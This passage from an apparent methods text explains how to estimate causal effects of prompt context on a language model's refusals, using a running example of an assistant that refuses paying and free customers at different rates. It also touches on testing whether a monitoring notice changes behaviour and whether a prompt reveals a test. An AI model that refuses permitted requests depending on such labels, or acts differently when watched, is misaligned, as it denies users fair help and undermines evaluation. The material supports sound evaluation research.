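Déletang and colleagues performed an experiment of this kind in a second maze, called floor-memory. A tile of grass or sand at the start of a wide corridor indicates which end of a T-junction holds the reward. In the results, grass goes with the left end and sand with the right. The agent sees only one tile around itself, so the cue is out of view by the time it reaches the junction. It must remember the cue internally or store the information outside itself.

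The researchers compared an agent that had an internal memory layer with one that had none. Both found the reward in nearly every run and walked along the side of the corridor where it was. With the grass cue, for example, the probability of being on the left halfway through was 0.984 for the agent with memory and 0.991 for the agent without. An agent without memory could succeed by heading for the correct wall while the cue was visible and then following that wall. But an observer would reasonably assume that both agents remembered the cue, because the task seems to require it.

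To separate the two explanations, the researchers let each agent see the cue and move freely for three steps. They then chose at random, with equal odds, whether to push the agent to the opposite wall. They estimated the probabilities from 1,000 runs for each case.

| Query | With internal memory | Without internal memory |
|---|---|---|
| P(end left \| grass) | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| P(end right \| sand) | 0.996 | 0.977 |
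| P(end left \| do(right wall), grass) | 0.996 | 0.107 |
| P(end right \| do(left wall), sand) | 0.996 | 0.004 |

The agent with memory crossed back to the correct side after the push. The other agent usually continued from its new position and reached the wrong end. It still reached the reward about one time in nine after a grass cue, but almost never after a sand cue. Déletang and colleagues do not explain this difference, but in both cases the agent had been using its own position as its memory.

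The push meets the first condition because a fair coin decides whether it happens, even though its direction depends on where the agent has gone and therefore on the cue. An agent that always walks on the left with a grass cue and on the right with a sand cue ends up on each side in half of the runs, whichever cue it gets. Across all the runs, the wall therefore gives no information about the cue. If the researchers had pushed the agent in 90% of runs, the wall would have been correlated with the cue again, with the sides switched. They would then have had to compare runs with the same cue, as the queries in the table already do.

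The second condition requires that the push matter only because it changes the agent's position. This is easy to accept for the agent without memory, which responds only to what it sees now. An agent with memory could also react to the disturbance itself. Pushing it across the corridor and straight back would test for this, because its position would end up unchanged. The agent with memory succeeded as often with the push as without it, so there is no sign of such a reaction here.

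### Systems that learn during the test

If a system keeps learning, each message changes the state in which it receives the next one. The cleanest way to test a single message is to save the system at one moment, make many copies, and send each copy one message with a randomly chosen label. This test measures how the label affects the system's next answer from that saved state, but not what months of such labels would do.

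Switching labels within one copy can hide the longer effect completely. Suppose the label on the current message has no influence, but the assistant's refusal rate depends on the labels it has already received. The rate falls linearly with the share of "paid" labels, from 30% if all were "free" to 10% if all were "paid". In a long random sequence, about half of the earlier labels are "paid", so the engineer sees a refusal rate of around 20% for both labels. If she gives some copies only "paid" messages and others only "free" ones, the rates after the first message are 10% and 30%.

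The variable she sets in the second test is the whole sequence of labels, so the effect belongs to the sequence and not to any one message. *Directed Information* (2026), a work on measuring the influence that one sequence has on another, connects interventions on an input process with causal conditioning. This means conditioning each output on the inputs and outputs so far, but never on later inputs:

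P(y₁, …, yₙ | do(x₁, …, xₙ)) = P(y₁ | x₁) × P(y₂ | y₁, x₁, x₂) × … × P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, x₁, …, xₙ)

The equation holds if the experimenter chooses each input using only the earlier inputs and outputs and independent randomness. Leaving out later inputs matters when she reacts to the answers, because a later input can then depend on an earlier answer. For example, if the engineer's rule is to write "free" after a refusal, you can tell from the label on the second message whether the assistant refused the first, but the label didn't cause that refusal.

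Dawid also considers successive interventions, each with its own regime indicator. In his proofs he treats these indicators as if they were independent random variables, although they stand for decisions. *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality* (2023) argues that this step does not fit his own framework, but shows that his conclusions are still correct.

Twenty messages, each with one of two labels, allow 1,048,576 sequences. That is too many to test, so the engineer has to choose a few that resemble real use, or assume that the influence of old messages eventually fades. If she gives ten copies 100 messages each, she collects 1,000 answers but only ten independent observations of what a sequence does. To compare the all-"paid" sequence with the all-"free" one, she should assign sequences to copies at random and treat each copy as one case.

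## How is the effect estimated when the experimenter chooses the context?

If every run starts from a saved state, the engineer can estimate the effect of the account type by counting refusals under each label. She follows six steps:

1. Name the variable and its values. The software will write "paid" or "free" in the same line above each message. (Other wordings of the same values may have other effects.)
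2. Fix the outcome and how to score it. She writes a rule for what counts as a refusal, and the rule covers partial help and answers that break off.
3. State the population of contexts, such as all single-message requests from the past month, and draw messages from it at random.
4. Assign the values, either by chance or by sending every message under both labels.
5. Run each message from a fresh state.
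6. Compare the outcomes by a method chosen in advance, and report the uncertainty.

In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) carry out step 5 by opening a new client instance with no earlier context for every run. They admit that nobody can verify that these runs are independent when the model is closed and reachable only through its provider's interface.

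The population in step 3 is part of what she is estimating. The average effect of the account type is

Δ = Σ_z P(z) [P(refusal | do(paid), do(z)) − P(refusal | do(free), do(z))]

where z is a message and P(z) is its share of the population. Suppose that the assistant now does respond to the label. It refuses 55% of sensitive requests marked "paid" and 35% of the same requests marked "free", but 5% of all other requests under either label. If half of the messages are sensitive, Δ is 10 percentage points. In the invented logs from earlier, 35% of messages were sensitive, so the same assistant would have an average effect of 7 points there. Many test sets contain more difficult requests than ordinary use does, and an effect measured on one of them needs reweighting before it describes customers.

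### Two independent groups

The engineer draws 1,000 different messages from a population in which half are sensitive, shuffles them, and sends 500 with each label. The assistant refuses 150 of the "paid" messages and 100 of the "free" ones, so the estimated effect is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. The standard error measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the true value by chance:

SE = √(0.30 × 0.70 / 500 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 500) ≈ 0.027

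The 95% confidence interval is 0.10 ± 1.96 × 0.027, or about 0.05 to 0.15. An interval calculated this way contains the true effect in about 95% of repetitions of the experiment. Zero is well outside this interval, so the result is good evidence that the assistant depends on account type.

She could have worked out beforehand how many runs she needed. To detect a difference between 30% and 20% with 80% power, meaning in four out of five experiments, each group needs

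n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.80) / 0.10² ≈ 290 runs.

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the 80% power. The effect is squared in the denominator, so small effects take many runs to detect. Detecting a difference between 25% and 20% takes almost 1,100 runs per group. The formula also gives the smallest effect an experiment can reliably detect, which is 2.8 standard errors. With 500 runs per group, that is between 7 and 8 percentage points. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports this smallest detectable effect beside each of its null results.

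### The same message under both labels

Chance may put more payroll requests in the "paid" group than in the "free" group. The engineer can remove this source of error by sending every message under both labels, which is called a paired design. For each message i, she subtracts its refusal rate under "free" from its refusal rate under "paid" to get a difference dᵢ. Her estimate is the average of these differences, d̄, and with n messages its standard error is

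SE = √(Σᵢ (dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1))).

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this calculation for comparing two models on the same questions, and the arithmetic is the same for comparing one model under two labels. Pairing helps as long as messages that are often refused under one label also tend to be often refused under the other.

She may also send each message several times under each label. With K runs per message and label, the variance of her estimate has two parts:

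Var(d̄) = ω²/n + (σ²_paid + σ²_free)/(nK)

Here ω² is the variance of the true effect across messages, and each σ² is the average run-to-run variance for one message under that label. More runs per message shrink only the σ² part, while more messages shrink both parts. If each message appears under only one label, with n messages per label, the sum of the two between-message variances in refusal probability replaces ω². That sum is usually much larger because it includes every difference between messages, not just differences in the label's effect.

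In the example, ω² is 0.01, the two within-message variances add up to 0.285, and the two between-message variances add up to 0.085. The engineer could spend 1,000 runs in any of these ways:

| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1,000 messages, one label each, one run | 0.027 |
| 500 messages, both labels, one run per label | 0.024 |
| 50 messages, both labels, ten runs per label | 0.028 |
| 100 messages, one label each, ten runs | 0.048 |

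In the last row, 100 prompts sampled ten times each give 1,000 answers, but only about as much information as 330 different messages sampled once. If the engineer treated the answers as independent, she would report 0.027 instead of 0.048, and her interval would be just over half as wide as it should be. She can avoid this mistake by computing one refusal rate per message and treating each message as one case.

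With a fixed budget, new messages are more useful than repeated runs, but repetition helps when messages are scarce. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example using HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and models that solve about half of them. Two models tested separately must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant. Either pairing or averaging over many runs lowers this threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang found that in paired comparisons, run-to-run noise, which pairing cannot remove, usually exceeds the noise from the choice of questions.

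Messages can also come in groups. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses 30 questions for each of two traits, with six paraphrases of every question, and treats these as 30 independent cases per trait, not 180. The engineer should likewise count ten requests from one customer as one group.

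Miller advises against reducing the noise by lowering the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how often a model departs from its most likely words, because this changes the behaviour under study. Suppose the first word of an answer decides whether it is a refusal, and the label raises the probability of a refusal from 0.2 to 0.3. At temperature zero, the assistant would help every time under either label, and the effect would disappear.

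### Why counting changed answers misleads

Many studies change a prompt and report how often the answer changed, but answers can change even when the prompt doesn't. If an assistant refuses a message with probability 0.3, two runs of that message disagree with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Kaplan cites a comparison of successive versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which repeating a question to the same version produced a different answer in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases.

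Subtracting this background doesn't fix the measure. Suppose the assistant refuses a message 30% of the time under "paid" and 20% under "free". A "paid" run and a "free" run disagree with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. Two "paid" runs disagree 42% of the time, so compared with that background, switching the label appears to make the answers more consistent. Two "free" runs disagree 32% of the time. In general, if the refusal rates are p and q, the disagreement between labels exceeds the average of the two backgrounds by (p − q)², so a ten-point difference in refusal rates adds only one percentage point of disagreement.

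In 24% of pairs the assistant refuses only under "paid", and in 14% only under "free". The effect is the difference, 10 percentage points. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes, compares the number of pairs in these two groups.

If the provider reveals the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers, the engineer can compare them directly. *Compared to What?* gives the example of a model whose probability of answering "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85. Counting only changes in the most likely answer would miss this drop, because that answer is still "yes".

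### Effects that an average misses

An average can stay the same while the behaviour changes. Suppose the engineer scores a refusal as 0, partial help as 1 and full help as 2. Under "free", the assistant refuses 20% of requests, partly helps with 20% and fully helps with 60%. Under "paid", it refuses 30%, never partly helps and fully helps with 70%. The mean score is 1.4 in both cases.

A distance between distributions detects such a change. Garcia-Lorite and Merino use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Here it is ½ × (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.2. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common.

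Estimated distances are almost never zero, even when the label has no effect. If a prompt has a refusal rate of 0.3, the observed rates in two sets of 100 runs will differ by about five percentage points on average. A permutation test checks whether the observed distance is larger than chance would produce. The engineer pools the answers, randomly splits them into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculates the distance. She repeats this B times. If c of the shuffled distances are at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is (1 + c)/(1 + B). In a paired design with one run per label, she instead randomly swaps or keeps the two labels within each message.

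Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, extend this idea to free text, where two answers are rarely identical. They draw k answers to the original prompt and k to the changed one, and turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They calculate how similar the original answers are to one another and how similar they are to the new answers. The test statistic is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another distance between distributions, applied to these two sets of scores. To get a p-value, they shuffle the answers rather than the scores, because scores that share an answer are correlated.

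In one test, Rauba and colleagues put instructions such as "Act as a doctor" before a medical question. For GPT-4, "comedian" gave a distance of 0.32 with a p-value below 0.001, while "doctor" gave 0.22, which was not significant. A distance of 0.22 was therefore within ordinary variation for that model, though without the test a reader could easily have taken it for an effect. They also point out that a non-significant result means only that the similarity measure detected no shift in meaning. If the embedding places a refusal to reset a password close to instructions for resetting it, the test may miss the change that the engineer cares about, so it works best alongside a direct count of refusals.

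### Showing that a variable makes little difference

Suppose the engineer also tests a notice that the session is monitored. The assistant refuses 102 of 500 messages with the notice and 100 of 500 without it. The difference is 0.4 points, with a 95% interval from about −4.6 to 5.4. This is far from significant, but the data are compatible with an effect of about five points in either direction. With few enough runs, any effect would go undetected. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which examines claims that shrinking a model preserves its accuracy, therefore committed in advance not to treat a failure to find a difference as equivalence.

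An equivalence test assumes that the effect is large enough to matter unless the data show otherwise. The engineer first states a margin m, the smallest effect that would matter. She then runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to reject an effect of +m or more and one to reject an effect of −m or less. If she can reject both, she concludes that the effect lies within the margin. Equivalently, she can check whether the 90% interval, here about −3.8 to 4.6 points, lies between −m and +m. She can therefore claim equivalence with a margin of five points, but the experiment is inconclusive with a margin of three.

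The experimenter should derive the margin from the intended use, as *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) requires, and must fix it before seeing the data. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) instead reports the tightest margin that its data support, which for the monitoring notice would be 4.6 points. This figure is useful, but *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* rightly calls such figures exclusion bounds. They show which effects the data rule out, and a reader still has to decide whether the remaining effects are negligible.

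An effect can be detectable but negligible by the stated standard. In *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, four models scored differently in the two languages according to McNemar tests, but the differences were at most 4.8 points, within the benchmark's ten-point margin. Almost any variable will show some effect with enough runs, so the size of the interval is more informative than the p-value.

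The usual standard error formula can mislead when outcomes are rare. If the assistant never reveals a password in 100 independent runs, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though the true rate could be as high as about 3%. At that rate, 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, of experiments would produce no such event. In general, zero events in n runs gives an upper 95% limit of about 3/n. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the engineer needs 3,000 runs without an event, and ten repetitions of each of 300 messages are not enough if a few unusual messages cause most of the failures.

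An average effect near zero can also result from effects that cancel. For example, the monitoring notice might raise refusals of payroll requests by ten points and lower refusals of refund requests by ten points. The engineer can check for this with the paired design. The observed variance of the differences dᵢ includes both ω², the variance of the effect between messages, and run-to-run variance, which is (σ²_paid + σ²_free)/K for the account type. If each message has at least two runs per value, the engineer can estimate the run-to-run variance and subtract it to estimate ω². An estimate clearly above zero means that the notice affects refusals for some messages, even if the average effect is near zero.

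### Testing many variables at once

If the engineer tests twenty variables that have no effect, each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, assuming the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/20 = 0.0025 and keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%. With this stricter threshold, detecting the difference between 30% and 20% takes about 550 runs per group instead of 290.

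Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee and detects at least as many effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. If the engineer can tolerate a few false alarms in a broad search, she can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the variables she reports. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model evaluations, applies either method to every comparison in an experiment, so a researcher can't correct only for the ones she chose to report.

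The role-playing test by Rauba and colleagues covers eight roles and nine models, or 72 tests, and their table marks 18 as significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce three or four, so some of the effects are surely real. But the Bonferroni threshold for 72 tests is about 0.0007, and only the results for "comedian" with GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 could meet it, because they are the only two the table lists as below 0.001. After the correction, most of the evidence that certain small models react to medical roles is no longer significant. Rauba and colleagues recommend this correction for families of prompt changes. It requires more than 1,400 shuffles here, because a permutation p-value from B shuffles can't be smaller than 1/(1 + B).

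The engineer can also search with one set of messages and confirm with another. Kaplan first tried questions on seven traits, picked the two that had shifted most clearly, and wrote new questions for those two. All the reported results come from the new questions, so choosing those traits could not inflate them.

### When the grader makes mistakes

With thousands of answers, the engineer will probably have a second language model decide which ones are refusals. Let its sensitivity Se be the share of true refusals that it recognises, and its specificity Sp the share of other answers that it correctly passes. If the true refusal rate is p, the grader reports

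Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p).

Schultzberg (2026) shows in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* that if the grader is equally accurate under both labels, the measured effect is the true effect multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the engineer's ten-point effect would be measured as 8.5 points. By this formula, a grader's constant biases can't create an effect, but they do shrink a real one. Kaplan's argument that such biases cancel when a grader rates a model before and after a change is therefore only partly right.

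It is much more harmful if the grader's accuracy differs between the groups. In Schultzberg's example, a change to a support agent raises the true share of good answers by 2 points, to 65%. If the grader's sensitivity is three points lower for the new answers, the measured change is a loss of 0.25 points. More runs narrow the interval around this wrong value but don't correct it.

A grader that sees the context variable may well differ in this way. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had language models answer questions again after reading the opinions of six invented people. Other models graded each final answer twice, once with those opinions visible and once without. The answer was identical both times, so any systematic change in the rating came from the grader. On questions about common misconceptions, Mistral-7B gave higher ratings when the visible opinions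 were all correct and lower ones when they were all wrong, while GPT-4o and three other graders did the opposite. Guerra and colleagues compare hiding the opinions from the grader to the practice in clinical trials, where the clinicians who assess patients often don't know who received the treatment.

The engineer should accordingly remove the account type before grading. Blinding isn't always enough, because the answer may mention the customer's plan, or the assistant may refuse paying customers so politely that the grader mistakes refusals for help. She can check by having people label a random sample of answers from each group. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses such a sample to estimate sensitivity and specificity and to correct the reported rate. Solving the formula above for p gives

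p = (reported rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Suppose the assistant truly refuses 20% of messages under both labels. The grader's sensitivity is 0.90 for both, but its specificity is 0.95 for "free" answers and only 0.90 for "paid" ones. It therefore marks 22% of "free" answers and 26% of "paid" answers as refusals. If the engineer corrects each rate with that group's own sensitivity and specificity, both return to 20%. If she uses the "free" values for both groups, the corrected "paid" rate is 24.7%, and the false effect grows from 4 to 4.7 percentage points. This is why *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) requires researchers to justify any calibration they share between the things they compare. The interval must also include the uncertainty from the labelled sample, which is often small.

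Changing the grader can also change the results. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three models grade 141 items from a safety benchmark. Differences between the graders accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score, and adding more items would not have reduced that part. When the same grader scores the answers for both labels, its general strictness mostly cancels out of the estimated effect, but the label's effect on its scoring does not. The engineer can grade the same stored answers with two or three models and report the effect separately for each.

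## What is being changed when the wording of a prompt is changed?

So far, the engineer has estimated only how writing "paid" or "free" above a message affects refusals. To make a broader claim, such as that the assistant treats paying customers differently, she has to assume that the added line changes nothing except the account type. This kind of assumption rarely holds for changes in wording. A researcher who wants to know whether a model's diagnoses depend on a patient's gender can replace "man" with "woman", change the pronouns, change the first name, or add a sentence saying the patient is female. All of these edits set gender to the same value, but the resulting texts also differ in length, in how common their words are, and in how much they draw attention to gender.

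### Versions of an intervention

The texts that express one value of a variable are versions of an intervention. The expression P(y | do(x)) has a single value only if all the versions have the same effect, so that

P(y | do(v)) = P(y | do(v′))

for any two texts v and v′ that express x. Epidemiologists call this assumption treatment variation irrelevance. If it fails, "the effect of gender" is not one number, and each estimate belongs to the texts that produced it.

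An experiment by Garcia-Lorite and Merino shows how much the effects of different versions can vary. They asked a small Gemini model to name the best music album ever, 50 times under each condition. It chose *The Dark Side of the Moon* in 90% of runs when given no other information, at a temperature of 0.8. When the user first said that he didn't like the album, the model never chose it. When the user called it overrated, the model still chose it in 74% of runs. If the variable is "the user has a low opinion of the album", its effect is either 90 or 16 percentage points, depending on the wording. People can enjoy an album they consider overrated, so the two sentences arguably don't mean the same thing. That is a good reason to define the variable more narrowly, but the remaining versions may still have different effects.

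Rewording a prompt can change a model's answer even when the facts stay the same. Garcia-Lorite and Merino also gave the model a borrower whose debt payments were 40% of income, along with rules that made this borrower a medium risk. They asked for the classification in five ways, and the model's rate of wrong "high risk" answers depended strongly on which request they used. Telling it to review the ratio didn't help. Some requests also asked for different kinds of answer, such as a category alone or a category with an explanation, so wording was not the only difference.

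### Comparing an edit with a paraphrase

In *Compared to What?*, Zihao Yang and colleagues measured how much of an apparent gender effect might come from rewording alone. They gave the language model DeepSeek-R1 919 medical exam questions, each describing a patient. Switching the patient's gender changed 14.9% of its answers (about 137), while paraphrasing one sentence without changing the gender changed 14.1% (about 130). The difference is well within chance. Without the paraphrase test, the 14.9% would have looked like evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender.

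Yang and colleagues turn this comparison into a general test. For each prompt p, they prepare the edit of interest, p′, and a paraphrase, p″, that changes about the same share of tokens (the words and word fragments a model processes). Another language model writes the paraphrase and gets up to 50 attempts to come within half a percentage point of the target share. The matching is necessary because larger rewrites change more answers. On one question, paraphrases that altered 5% of the tokens changed 6% of the answers from Llama-3.1-8B, while paraphrases that altered 60% changed 14%. The researchers then calculate, for each prompt,

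Δᵢ = d(pᵢ, pᵢ′) − d(pᵢ, pᵢ″)

where d is a distance between the model's answer probabilities under two prompts, such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence. A one-sided paired t-test checks whether the average of Δᵢ is above zero, which would mean that the edit moves the answers further than the paraphrase does.

Yang and colleagues applied the test to MedPerturb, a dataset of clinical descriptions. Its creators had reported that changes to a patient's gender or writing style influenced language models more than human experts. Yang and colleagues used 100 descriptions, three questions about what care the patient needed, and four edits, which switched the gender, removed it, added hesitant language or added colourful language. With two Llama models and five measures of change, this made 120 tests. After correction for multiple testing, five were significant, all for colourful language on the smaller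 model.

They also compared the edits with the variation between repeated runs of an unchanged prompt. The edit's effect exceeded this variation in 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but in 12 of those 14 it did not exceed the effect of paraphrasing. In those 12 cases, editing the text affected the answers, but the experiment gives no reason to attribute this to gender or style, because a paraphrase of the same size changed them about as much.

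The test can detect a strong effect. When Yang and colleagues switched the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male, 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger model's answers changed. With only 100 descriptions, the test could still miss smaller effects. A paraphrase may also accidentally change the meaning, such as by making a patient sound less reliable, and the gender edit's effect must then exceed the effect of a real change in content. Yang and colleagues therefore interpret their null results as a failure to distinguish the edits from paraphrases, not as evidence that gender has no effect.

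### Changed answers and signed differences

The paraphrase comparison matters most for measures that ignore direction, such as the share of changed answers. In an average signed difference, opposite movements cancel. Write the change in the probability of a refusal for message i as

dᵢ = τᵢ + νᵢ

where τᵢ is the effect of the account type and νᵢ is the effect of the incidental change in wording. If νᵢ averages zero across messages, it makes the estimate of the average effect noisier but doesn't bias it. It still adds to the number of changed answers, even when every τᵢ is zero.

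Suppose that changing "free" to "paid" alters 150 of 1,000 answers, while a paraphrase alters 141. These counts are too close to show that the label does more than a paraphrase, but they leave out the direction of the changes. If 110 of the 150 answers changed from help to refusal and 40 changed the other way, the refusal rate rose by 7 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 4.6 to 9.4.

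Although the rates of change are nearly equal (14.9% and 14.1%), switching patients from male to female could still make a particular diagnosis more common. A researcher can calculate whether it does, even though diagnoses have no natural order.

Yang and colleagues found a directional effect of this kind in another task. They gave two Qwen3 models biographies of professors and nurses, asked for each person's profession, and recorded the log-odds of "professor" over "nurse". They coded a switch to female as +1 and a switch to male as −1, then regressed the change in log-odds on this code. The coefficient was about −0.5, so if the two professions were equally likely, a switch to female would lower the probability of "professor" from 50% to about 38%. The probabilities were seldom so close to even. On the larger model, switching gender changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing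 did, so counting changed answers would have made the bias look negligible. The bias may be negligible in practice on this task, but its direction is clear.

A signed difference can still be biased, because incidental changes may all push it the same way. If the text for "paid" is always longer than the text for "free", and longer prompts get more refusals, νᵢ does not average zero. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes how Perkowski (2025) distinguished two kinds of error in digital twins, which are language models prompted to answer as particular people. An error that a twin makes under both conditions cancels from the difference, but an error that comes from one condition's prompt remains. To expose the second kind, the engineer has to vary the words that express the account type. Paraphrasing only the rest of the message doesn't expose it, because the same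 words still accompany "paid" every time.

| Question | Measure | What to compare with |
|---|---|---|
| Does this edit affect the answers at all? | Distance between output distributions | Repeated runs of the unedited prompt |
| Does it affect them more than rewording does? | Share of changed answers, or average distance | Paraphrases that change as much text |
| Does the variable push answers one way? | Average signed difference | Several wordings of each value |

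The difference affects how we read Yang and colleagues' results on DiscrimEval, a benchmark for demographic bias in high-stakes decisions. Across its 70 scenarios, changing a person's gender, race or age shifted the log-odds of the two Llama models' decisions by up to one unit. None of the 14 demographic contrasts had an effect significantly different from that of a paraphrase of the same size. But if a shift that large went in the same direction in most scenarios, paraphrase effects that were equally large but had no consistent direction would not explain it.

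To be a fair comparison, a paraphrase should preserve the meaning, change a similar amount of text, and change words that matter about as much to the task. The last condition is the hardest to meet. Switching gender mostly replaces pronouns, whereas a paraphrase may reword a symptom. For a short label, the engineer can make a closer comparison by changing something else in the same line that shouldn't matter, such as the last digit of a customer number.

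### What the model infers from a stated value

Even if every wording of "paid" had the same effect, the label could still convey more than the account type, because language models infer unstated details from what a prompt states. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) gives the example of a simulated person aged 65. Stating the age may also lead the model to infer retirement, poorer health or a different income.

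Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, found the problem in simulated shoppers. They set the price of each of 40 grocery products at 11 levels, from zero to twice the regular price, and asked GPT-4o-mini to fill in details that the prompt had left open. Raising a product's price made the model report that the shopper had paid more for it last time, that a competing product cost more and that the expiry date was later. In a real experiment, changing the shelf price would alter none of these.

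The simulated demand also differed from that of real people. In a survey of 991 people, willingness to buy fell as the price rose. The model's purchases first rose with the price and then fell, even when Gui and Toubia left out the price of zero. The model may have inferred from a low price that something was wrong with the product. But Gui and Toubia elicited the unstated details in separate prompts, so the correlations don't prove that these inferences caused the shape of the demand curve.

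Gui and Toubia set the prices themselves, independently of the model's state, so they did measure the effect of each prompt on the model's answers. But the prompt is ambiguous. It could mean "What does a shopper do if the store sets the price to $5?" or "What does a shopper do on finding that the price happens to be $5?" If the true answers differ, a single answer can't be right for both questions. Since models learn mostly from records of what happened, Gui and Toubia expect them to answer the second.

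Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, express this in a formula. Let u be the facts about a simulated person that the prompt leaves unstated. A researcher who sets x wants to average over u with the weights P(u), as in Huber's formula for an intervention, but the model's answers follow

Σ_u P(y | x, u) P(u | x).

The experimenter has intervened on the text, but the model treats x as an observation within the scene the text describes. The formula is an idealisation, since nobody has shown that language models carry out exactly this calculation.

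Suppose the support assistant ignores the account type itself but refuses 60% of payroll requests when it takes the customer to be a firm and 20% when it doesn't. From "paid" it infers an 80% chance that the customer is a firm, and from "free" a 20% chance. It then refuses 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52% of the requests marked "paid" and 28% of those marked "free". This 24-point effect of the label is real and would affect customers. But if every message stated that the customer was a firm, the assistant would refuse 60% under both labels.

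Text that a model wrote itself can mislead it in a similar way. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a sequence model learns from records of the expert's games. The model then plays without knowing where the prize is, so it picks each box with probability ½. If it treats its own choice as an observation, it becomes certain that the prize is in the box it picked, because the expert only ever opened a box that held the prize:

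P(prize in box 1 | choose box 1) = 1

P(prize in box 1 | do(choose box 1)) = ½

The second line is correct, because a blind guess carries no information about the prize. Ortega and colleagues conclude that a model should treat its own actions as interventions and only what comes from outside as observations. The engineer could run into this problem if she edits the assistant's earlier replies. If she inserts a refusal, the assistant may infer that it had a reason to refuse.

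Lin and colleagues detect such inferences with negative control outcomes, which are facts that the treatment could not change in reality but that depend on the same unstated traits. After each run, the engineer could ask the assistant how many people it thinks the customer employs. Changing a label can't change a firm's size, so if the answers differ between "paid" and "free", the assistant is inferring the firm's size from the label. Similar answers are weaker evidence that the assistant isn't making such inferences, because the question may miss the trait that matters.

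### Stating, varying or accepting the other variables

The most obvious remedy is to state the variables that the model would otherwise infer. In Gui and Toubia's simulation, adding demographic details brought the demand curve closer to the human one but did not fully correct it. Stating a competing product's price created a new problem. In their Coca-Cola example, simulated shoppers then bought Coca-Cola if and only if it cost no more than its competitor, whereas real shoppers often don't check the competitor's price. When Gui and Toubia increased the stated traits from 14 to 30, predictions first improved and then got worse. Lin and colleagues likewise found that stating traits relevant to the treatment and outcome reduced the bias, while stating less relevant traits gave inconsistent results and sometimes increased it.

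Stating that a person has no preference may not fix the preference variable at all. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed a simulated user's attitude to risk or time and checked whether unrelated choices, such as the colour of a phone case, also changed. They tested five models on 477 artificial decision settings. When the prompt stated a clear preference on the unrelated matter, at most 3.6% of the settings showed a shift of more than 15 percentage points. When it stated that the user had no preference, between 37.7% and 76.3% did, depending on the model. The first result is less reassuring than it looks, because a model can pass that test by choosing the colour the prompt names.

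In simulated investment decisions, colour labels on the funds' brochures changed the estimated effect of risk attitude by 25.5 percentage points, even though the prompts declared no colour preference. The models correctly described the user as neutral when asked, yet their choices still shifted, so a negative control that relies on the model's own report can miss the problem. Ren and colleagues traced most of the unwanted influence to the model reading the risk description directly as it evaluates the options. Blocking this reading removed 72% to 88% of the shift but also weakened the effect of risk attitude on the choices it was supposed to affect.

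Gui and Toubia's preferred remedy is to tell the model that the price was drawn at random. The model then has the information that someone set the price, which in Huber's account distinguishes an intervention from an observation. Across several GPT models, the new prompt reduced the average error against the human survey by between 1% and more than 60%. But it also cast the model as an expert predicting customers' behaviour, whereas the old prompt had cast it as a customer. The change of prompt is therefore a compound edit, and some of the gain may come from the change of role.

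Such a notice would not suit the engineer's original question. In normal use, the assistant's prompts never include a statement that the account type is random, and adding one could reveal that she is running a test. The notice is more useful when a researcher is using the model to simulate how people would respond than when the model's own behaviour is the subject.

The second remedy is to vary what the engineer cannot hold fixed. She can write ten versions of each label, assign them at random and average the results. Suppose the refusal rate varies across wordings of the same label with a standard deviation of four points. With one wording per label, wording alone gives the estimated effect a standard error of √(4² + 4²), or 5.7 points, however many messages she sends. With ten wordings per label, this falls to 1.8 points. The average depends on how she weights the versions, so she should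 choose wordings that customers or the company's software would plausibly produce. If one version has an effect opposite to the rest, she should report it separately.

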